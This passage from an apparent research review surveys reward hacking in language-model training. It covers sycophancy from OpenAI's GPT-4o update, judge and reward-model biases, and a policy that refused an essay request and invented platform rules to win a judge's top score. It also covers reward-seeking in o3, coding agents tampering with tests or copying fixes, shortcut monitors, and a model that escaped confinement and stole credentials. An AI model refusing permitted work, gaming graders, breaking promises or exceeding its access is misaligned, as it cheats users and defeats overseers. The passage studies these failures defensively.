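The denominators don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy has no influence on $Z$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. When one compares two outputs, the rescaling cancels:

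$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a grader adds 0.1 to the score of any answer that opens with a compliment, and answers with and without compliments are otherwise equally good. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.02$, the bonus multiplies the odds of a compliment by $e^5$, or about 148. If 1% of answers opened with a compliment before training, the odds go from 1:99 to 148:99, so about 60% do afterward. If 10% did before, the share rises to 94%. Going from 1% to 60% adds about 2.09 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty subtracts 0.042 from the average reward, but the extra compliments add 0.059. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and the share rises from 1% to 2.7%.

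The policy will also give up some quality to get the grader's bonus for flattery. If a plain answer deserves a score 0.05 higher than a flattering one, a bonus of 0.1 still puts the flattering answer 0.05 ahead, and training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by about 12.

Real runs may not reach these figures. But without the KL penalty, which many engineers now leave out, the multiplier has no upper limit, and the habit grows until training ends or another part of the reward counteracts it.

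Wang and colleagues call traits like these "survivor features" because they survive when a grader reduces many qualities to one number. They argue that policies learn these traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

### Length and formatting

Length is the most familiar survivor feature. Reward models trained on human choices usually favour long answers, unlike Li and colleagues' frozen critic.

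Results on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark suggest how much style can sway a judge. GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and an optional "style control" estimates how much the judge rewards length and formatting and removes that part from the score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports scores with and without this adjustment. In creative writing, the open model OpenThinker2-32B has a raw score of 35.3%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 22.8%. With style control, OpenThinker2 falls to 4.2% and Claude rises to 47.2%.

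Such a large reversal suggests that style accounted for most of OpenThinker2's raw score. The reversal may overstate the bias, because the adjustment doesn't separate padding from the extra detail that sometimes makes a longer story better.

Correcting a leaderboard is also easier than correcting a reward, because the models on a leaderboard don't adapt to the correction. Length corrections didn't prevent a later decline in DPO or under Li and colleagues' continuous reward. A length correction removes only the bonus for length, and its size is estimated from outputs that the policy will soon stop producing.

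### Agreement with the user

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy.

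OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how changing them can have such an effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering, mistaken answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and user ratings score it 0.3 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.15 lower overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it scores 0.05 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, training would divide the odds of flattery by about 1,800 in the first case and multiply them by 12 in the second.

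OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Results on its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers. The user trial was a weak check because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. If users reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too.

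In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were recent and came from real users, but they still made the reward worse, so fresh human feedback does not always keep a grader reliable.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good. Such tests can stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but they don't change the reward that produced it. The public noticed the bias, but OpenAI gave no figure for how much more often the updated model agreed with users, so the case doesn't show how large the bias was.

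### A judge's preference for its own style

A language model used as a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Earlier research found that judges recognise and favour their own outputs. Later work attributed part of this preference to familiarity, meaning that a judge gives higher scores to text it would have been likely to write, regardless of who wrote it.

This kind of bias would make a policy more repetitive. Suppose a judge's score includes a bonus of $c\log\pi_J(y)$, where $\pi_J(y)$ is the probability that the judge itself would write the output. Leaving the rest of the reward aside, the optimal policy is

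$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;\pi_J(y)^{c/\beta}.$$

If the policy began as a copy of the judge and $c$ equals $\beta$, this is the square of the starting probability. An output that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. With $c = 4\beta$, it becomes 32 times as likely, and the policy soon writes little except the outputs that were already most probable under the two models.

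The preference doesn't appear in every test, however. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues looked for it while developing an AI coach for dental hygiene students (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). They fine-tuned two small models from different families, Granite and Qwen, on up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then scored the models' answers to 200 new scenarios on seven measures. The researchers would flag a judge if it favoured its own family more than a control judge did, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. They also checked whether judges favoured the source of the training data. No judge met the criterion for either bias.

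The test was small, and no dental hygienist graded the answers, so nobody knows which scores were right. The design may also have hidden some of the bias, because both models had learned to write like Claude and may have kept little of the Granite or Qwen style for a judge to favour. A policy in reinforcement learning often keeps much more of its original style.

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges from different families can reduce a bias that only some of them share. If one judge in three gives a bonus of 0.1 and the others give none, the average bonus is 0.033, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it multiplies the odds by about 5 instead of 148. If all three give the bonus, averaging doesn't reduce it at all. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge. The study used the panel to grade finished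 work, not to train a policy.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Developers build reward models from pretrained language models, and some of the pretrained model's biases remain. These biases may have nothing to do with the people who labelled the reward model's data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

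In an earlier study of the same reward models, one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To test whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which relate to individual goals (such as "success"), and communion words, which relate to bonds with others (such as "friends"). Across 54 versions of the questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. These differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based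 models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The same difference appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words before fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through training. According to the formula for the optimal policy, this reward is proportional to $\log(\pi_{\text{Llama}}/\pi_{\text{Gemma}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. They weighted this log ratio by how often the models would use each token, to keep very rare tokens from dominating. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, the implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

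Preference data reduces the difference. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons, one from Llama and one from Gemma. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to make the gap small. Even that wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion more than the Gemma ones did. A pair that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly. The method used to train that pair was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

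This is probably because preference data rarely covers such questions. The reward model learns little about love and freedom from comparisons of coding answers, so it relies on what it learned in pretraining.

Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, but the reward model's preference between them came from its base model rather than from the annotators. Most developers select a base model for its performance. If the policy and the reward model come from the same family, the preference affects both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $r$, and the KL penalty helps to preserve it. Christian and colleagues trained no policies, though, and most of their evidence concerns one-word answers, so it is unknown how much of the difference would remain in a page of advice.

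### Reasoning judges as frozen graders

A judge that is misled by surface features might do better if it reasons before giving a score. Liu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with a design modelled on Gao's. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning. It rated answers to a wide range of everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores both to train smaller judges and to evaluate the policies.

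The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and each learned from about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

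for predicting $\hat s$ when the gold score was $s$, and −1 for an invalid answer. A judge that predicted 7 when the gold score was 9 earned 0.95. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format.

Liu and colleagues then froze the judges and used them to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. Every non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking. The policies' scores from their training judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising to the end of training.

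A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers didn't predict which of these would happen. Agreement here is a standard statistic on which 100 means perfect agreement.

| Frozen judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
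| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but policies hacked the third and earned high gold scores with the fourth. Only the fourth was trained on the gold judge's reasoning. Judges trained on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, generally produced policies with lower gold scores.

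Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, but none fixed the problems with the largest non-reasoning judge. The exponential formula may explain why. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead on a scale from 0 to 9 multiplies an output's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This is only a rough estimate because GRPO rescales the scores, but even the strongest penalty was probably weak compared with the rewards.

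Policies trained with reasoning judges received high gold scores, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that one of these policies was refusing requests and inventing rules to justify the refusals. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a line suggesting that the response had ended, a note saying that the refusal was correct and well explained, and an invented set of rules that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change. The gold judge accepted the invented rules in its reasoning and gave the refusal a 9. The Llama policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

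The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which fits a policy that found a trick and then used it on every prompt. The judges already had instructions to give very poor scores to answers crafted to win high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this specific trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts. Its answers added requirements to the user's request that the answers already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these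 as the user's own. The scores include style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, but this adjustment didn't expose either policy. Policies trained from the other two starting models didn't do as well on this benchmark.

Liu and colleagues regard the reasoning judges as more effective, and they were better at producing policies that the gold judge scored highly, but a user who wanted an essay from those policies did not get one. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also picks up its weaknesses, so the same answers fool both. The gold score fell when the non-reasoning judges were used, which at least gave a warning, but with the reasoning judges both scores rose together and only reading the outputs revealed the failure.

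Liu and colleagues suggest remedies including ensembles of judges, but they didn't test any. A panel of the small judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might not have helped much, since similar tricks worked on all three. These judges aren't independent, because the small judge learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. A panel of judges from unrelated developers might do better.

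### Following the instructions or the grader

Beyond specific biases such as a preference for length or flattery, a policy may learn a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. In July 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published a test for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The paper gives an example from a late stage of training OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

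A model may suspect that a statement in its prompt is a test, so the researchers changed what it believed in another way. They fine-tuned it on invented articles, textbooks and papers that described the preferences of its graders as fact. One copy of the model read that graders reward one way of writing loops in code, called list comprehensions, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

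$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the user has a negative gap. Comparing two copies also rules out the possibility that the documents simply made comprehensions more familiar.

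The researchers applied the test to several stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed comparatively flat when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the grader gap didn't grow just because later models were more easily swayed by whatever they read.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300 trials per condition. The late model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described graders that reward finishing the task, and 9% when they had described graders that reward honesty. For an early model,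 the figures were 40% and 24%.

With 300 trials, sampling error is about ±5 points on the late gap of 78 points and ±7 on the early gap of 16, so the gap clearly grew by more than sampling error would explain. These margins don't include variation between fine-tuning runs. The late model broke its promise about as often without any documents as in the 87% condition, so the documents about task completion didn't make it dishonest. Its behavior changed when it was given the documents about honesty, which made it honest, apparently because it now expected honesty to be rewarded.

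The researchers also tried the method on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on the coding test, against 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. The method therefore seems to measure something real, but the o3 results describe unreleased stages of one model, and how much the gap grew varied by task.

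Reward-seeking of this kind would change how biases spread. The Llama policy in Liu's experiment needed hundreds of steps to find a trick that worked, but a model that acts on its beliefs about its grader could start exploiting a bias as soon as it read about the bias.

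## Frozen tests and answer checkers

A rule that compares two numbers does not reward flattery or long answers. In 2025, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its reasoning model R1, comparing final answers in mathematics with known ones and running programs against tests. In their report on both models, DeepSeek's researchers explained that they had found that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining it would take extra computing power and complicate the procedure. When training R1 itself, they used learned reward models for requests that have no checkable answer.

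Developers can retrain a reward model each time it fails, but this adds expense, and DeepSeek preferred a grader that wouldn't need retraining. Whether tests and answer checkers can go without it depends on how often they are wrong at the start and on whether a policy can make them wrong more often.

### Right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. If the reference answer is 0.5, a simple rule may reject "one half" or "50%". Huang and colleagues measured such errors on several mathematics datasets in a 2025 study of rule-based and model-based verifiers. The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones on average, and this rate rose as the policies became stronger. A frozen rule can therefore lose accuracy during a run even if the policy doesn't exploit it. The harm is usually limited, because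 a policy can learn to write its answers in a form the rule recognises, and random rejections only slow its learning.

Developers can replace the rule with a language model that decides whether two answers are equivalent. In the same study, such verifiers recognised many more right answers on a fixed set of examples. But when Huang and colleagues trained policies against them, some policies found patterns that the verifiers wrongly accepted, and verifiers fine-tuned for the job were especially easy to fool. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also from 2025, Zhao and colleagues gave language-model judges a question, its reference answer and a response that contained no answer, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Some judges accepted these responses up to 80% of the time. The researchers had discovered the weakness when a policy in training stopped solving problems and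 wrote only opening phrases.

The 14% is an average over ordinary answers, while the 80% is a worst case that the researchers searched for. Training also pushes a policy toward such cases. For example, if a policy solves 30% of its problems and the judge accepts 95% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones and 80% of empty phrases, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.32, while an empty phrase earns 0.80. Solving every problem would earn 0.95, but this policy can't do that, so the empty phrase is its best available strategy.

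Judging is even harder when no reference answer exists. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared judges on records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, such as booking a table. One earlier judge accepted at least 45% of the failed attempts, and another accepted at least 22%. If an agent succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks and the first judge accepts all 30, it also accepts about 32 of the 70 failures, so more than half of the attempts that training would reinforce are failures.

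Rosset and colleagues built a judge that accepted only 1% to 8% of failures. It writes its rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes and applies the criteria in one step tends to fit them to the agent's behaviour. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's own account. The rubrics accounted for roughly half of the gain in agreement with human annotators. Early versions often contained requirements that the user had never stated, which can also make a judge reject good work. The final design took an expert 32 experiments over three weeks. The judge's error rates come from a fixed set of attempts, which is an easier test than judging a policy that is rewarded for every failure the judge misses.

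### Tests that don't match the task

Test suites for code also make both errors. In early 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from public Python projects. Software developers had screened the tasks by hand in 2024. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the tests reject correct solutions on about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

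The Qwen Team found similar faults in the tasks it builds automatically from fixes to public code. The written instruction can omit requirements that the original developers settled in a private discussion or took from an old project convention. Some instructions were only a few words long, and some tests passed only if the code reproduced a typo from the original fix. *The Verification Horizon* therefore assesses whether each task's instruction is clear enough to act on and whether its tests check what the instruction requires.

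An agent answers both questions after exploring the software, running commands and reading the tests. The Qwen Team compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The agent judged clarity well, but had more trouble judging whether the tests matched the instruction. Even when it could consult worked examples and the original fix, about a quarter of the tasks it approved on this point had mismatched tests, according to the annotators. It also failed to approve about 13% of the tasks whose tests did match.

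Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks that an earlier Qwen model never solved than among tasks it usually solved. An engineer who sees a policy fail every attempt may conclude that the task is too hard, when in fact no reasonable solution would pass its tests. After the Qwen Team filtered out the faulty tasks, a policy trained on the rest did better on two code-repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

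Tests can also be too weak. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers scored each program with a secure set of checks and an insecure set that left room for exploits, and used the difference between the two rewards to measure hacking. The difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and they couldn't produce a high rate of hacking in any run their budget allowed. Many of the programs that scored higher on the insecure checks were genuine attempts with bugs that those checks missed. Weak tests evidently don't always lead to hacking, though a more capable policy might have found the exploits sooner.

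### Shortcuts around the tests

The Qwen Team found shortcuts more easily. Before training, it removed later changes from the software's recorded history, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed full records of a Qwen-Turbo model's work on the training tasks, including every command it ran and every file it opened.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
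|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates in the middle rows as a sign that its precautions had removed most of the reward for those behaviours. The rates could also be low because agents have more reason to tamper with the evaluation when they are stuck on a hard task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants a weakness in each task and records whether agents exploit it, found that they tend to do so more on harder tasks. A low pass rate among agents that tampered therefore doesn't show that tampering failed to help them. Retrieving a finished solution was clearly associated with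 success, and hardening the test suite would not have prevented this, since a copied fix passes every test that the original passes.

To fix this, the team kept the tests frozen throughout training and added a monitor that checks how a solution was reached as well as the result. The monitor compares the record of each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening a page that shows the original fix, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent reads new attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a recurring shortcut, the team adds the pattern to the list for the next round.

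The Qwen Team compared policies trained with and without the monitor on three SWE-bench variants. The team reported the averages below, except for the last row, which is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Set off the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and set off the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without setting it off ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
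| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor that penalises shortcuts in training also determines which passes count as clean. If the policy discovered a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list, the attempt would count as clean, so the drop to 0.56% shows only that the policy stopped using the listed shortcuts. Regular additions to the list weaken this objection, but the reviewer that proposes them is a language model that can also miss shortcuts. Human engineers could find out whether the policy uses unlisted shortcuts by reading a random sample of clean passes.

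It is also hard to tell how much of the 20-point rise in clean passes reflects greater skill. An attempt that looked up the fix counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without it. If the unmonitored policy could have solved all the tasks where it looked up the fix, its true rate would be 68.79%, and the monitored policy would be almost 8 points worse. If it could have solved none of them, the monitored policy is 20 points better. The true difference is presumably somewhere between these two.

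The changes during training are more persuasive than the final figures. Without the monitor, the share of clean passes fell sharply late in the run, while the share of attempts that passed the tests could stay high. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models, whereas the proxy reward here was a set of executable tests.

Adding more tests may be a poor substitute for reading the record of an agent's work. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files, and compared ways of catching them. Tests hidden from the agents improved detection only slightly. A language-model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, but this result doesn't show how well it works in borderline cases.

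Fixed defences have held in at least one demanding setting. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) collected 1,300 attempts at very long software projects. In 13.8% of them, the agent took at least one step that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2%, or 132 attempts, it handed in work that clearly bypassed the checks. None of the 132 earned any reward. The benchmark's developers attack their own tasks before releasing them, restrict what an agent can reach while it works, and use a second agent to inspect qualities that tests can't measure, such as how a program looks. However, the count includes only bypasses that someone identified, and agents in a benchmark can't learn from repeated failure. In training, the same defences would discourage the bypasses they caught, but once an agent found one they missed, the reward would reinforce it.

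Some tasks leave agents almost nothing to exploit. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents' records on several tasks and found no cheating on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. On BFCL, which measures how well a model calls software functions, a judge flagged most runs for cheating, and auditors agreed in most cases. Of the 36 cases the researchers classified, 24 came from two models, and nearly all of those involved writing training examples to match test items the model had failed. The researchers conclude that the task determines whether agents cheat and the model determines how.

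### Web pages and users' replies

Tests cover even less of the user's intent when the task is to build a web page. Code can run without errors and still produce a page with overlapping text or a button that does nothing. The Qwen Team first tried a static judge, which reads the code, looks at screenshots and scores the page against a checklist averaging 26 items.

On 671 tasks, static judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human annotators did. The reported Kendall's $\tau$ values of 0.714 and 0.786 mean that 24 and 25 of the 28 pairs of models were in the same order as the annotators put them. On individual comparisons between two pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, while guessing would achieve about 33% if ties count as a third possible verdict. The judge that ranked the models better agreed with people less often on these comparisons. Averaging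 over hundreds of tasks cancels many of a judge's errors, so the same judge can be good enough for a leaderboard but poor as a reward, because reinforcement learning depends on its verdicts about single outputs.

Policies trained against static judges learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The Qwen Team then built an interactive judge that operates the web page. A language model uses the task and the page's structure to plan a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the screen, and a second model marks the recording against a checklist. Policies trained with this judge scored higher on tests, and their code stayed about the same length.

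The Qwen Team attributes the improvement to a reward based on how the page behaves instead of how the code reads. But the judge still receives the source code along with the recording, so it could still favor longer code. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which the judge picked the best of four outputs and the team fine-tuned a model on its choices. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 in human evaluation and from 1,509 to 1,545 on an automated benchmark. Fine-tuning once on selected outputs gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a judge's errors than a long reinforcement learning run does.

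For everyday programming work, the Qwen Team used feedback from users. It collected 125,528 working sessions between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each user reply as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. Because a language model interprets each reply, the labels still contain some of the errors a model judge would make, although the Qwen Team calls users the most faithful graders.

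No prepared test suite can cover every detail of a large project's finished code, because the specification leaves most of them open. For such projects, the Qwen Team used an agent that checks the code against the specification over several rounds. Training data this agent selected worked better than the same amount chosen at random.

### What a proof leaves open

Tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them and fail on all the others. A program verifier instead proves that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The specification consists of preconditions, which must hold when the program starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it ends. The verifier turns these conditions into statements to prove, called proof obligations. It usually also needs hints from the programmer, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats.

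Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models with such a verifier as the grader. A policy could satisfy it dishonestly by weakening the specification until any program meets it, or by inserting an instruction to take a difficult step for granted. After every submission, an audit therefore checks that the specification is unchanged and that the proof assumes nothing it ought to establish. With $\Omega$ for the weighted share of obligations proved, the score is

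$$s = \Omega \;-\; 1\cdot[\text{audit failed}] \;-\; 3\cdot[\text{proof check failed}] \;+\; 2\cdot[\text{verified, proof intact}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the audit withholds the bonus from anyone who has altered the specification.

To calculate $\Omega$, Ma and colleagues count the obligations of each type before the attempt begins. In code-writing tasks, postconditions have a weight of 1 and safety conditions, such as staying within the bounds of a list, a weight of 0.5. If a task has only these two types and a program meets one of two postconditions and all the safety conditions, $\Omega$ is $(1\times0.5 + 0.5\times1)/1.5$, or about 0.67. A complete proof scores 3. A program that the verifier accepts only because the policy changed the specification scores at most 0, and one with an assumed step scores at most −2. Honest partial work scores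 at least as high as cheating, and it also gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails.

The method improved results by its own measure, the share of held-out tasks on which the model wrote both a program and a valid proof. On DafnyBench, a collection of small verified programs, that share rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that only distinguished success from failure, it reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, a set based on real repairs to Python projects, the method raised the share from 56.3% to 100%.

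None of this establishes that the specification is right. One of Ma and colleagues' examples is a program that searches a list for a value $x$ and returns its position, or the length of the list if $x$ isn't there. It has three postconditions:

- the result lies between 0 and the length of the list;
- if the result is less than the length, the item at that position is $x$;
- no item before that position is $x$.

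If the author forgot the third requirement, a program that always returns the length of the list, and so always reports that the value is missing, would still meet the other two on every input. The verifier would accept the program, and the audit would find the specification intact. The audit protects the specification from changes by the policy but can't detect a requirement that a person left out.

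Each SWE-Proof task contains a simplified program that captures the behaviour the repair requires, and the proof is about that program, not the project's full code. In a separate version of the task, the model also had to write the repair itself, which was judged by the project's own hidden tests. The share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The two versions differ, so the 27.5% left unresolved is not necessarily the share of proved programs that were wrong. Some of the failures may also be due to faulty tests, because SWE-Proof takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests OpenAI found flawed.

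A specification can also be correct but not worth meeting. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han et al., 2026) gives the example of an imposing equation containing the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function. A short script generated it, a computer verified it immediately, and it amounts to $1+1=2$. A proof checker that rewarded new theorems would score it as highly as an important theorem.

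They study this in an idealised model of mathematics, where every statement is either invalid, valid but trivial, or valuable. A generator writes an endless series of statements. It has a perfect checker for validity, but learns about value only from the existing literature, which contains a fraction $\alpha$ of all valuable statements. The checker lets the generator avoid all invalid statements, but doesn't help it tell valuable statements from trivial ones, because both pass.

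For a family of especially difficult cases, they prove how large a share of the valuable statements a generator can be sure of eventually producing:

$$\text{finitely many trivial statements: } \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad\quad \text{infinitely many: } 1-\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

If the literature contains a fifth of what is valuable, a generator that eventually stops producing trivia can guarantee only 10% of what is valuable, while one that never stops producing trivia can guarantee 90%. The trivia can become very rare, since about $\sqrt{N}$ trivial statements among the first $N$ are enough, or 1,000 in the first million.

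The theorem is about the limit of an infinite series, so it doesn't predict what a policy would write in a training run of ordinary length. It also matters less for most current training, because people choose the problems and have already decided what is worth proving. The difficulty arises when the model proposes its own theorems and the checker is the only grader.

### Models trained on flawed environments

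The faulty tests described so far led to policies that do their tasks badly or dishonestly. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked whether a policy that learns to cheat on tests also misbehaves elsewhere. They took a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, and trained it on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable, each made up of a task, its software and its grader. They regard the result as a plausible stand-in for a training run by a developer who had not worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

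The model learned to cheat in training and behaved worse in simulations, where it broke out of its confinement, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when it appeared that a grader would reward it. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack, which is good evidence that the training caused this behaviour.

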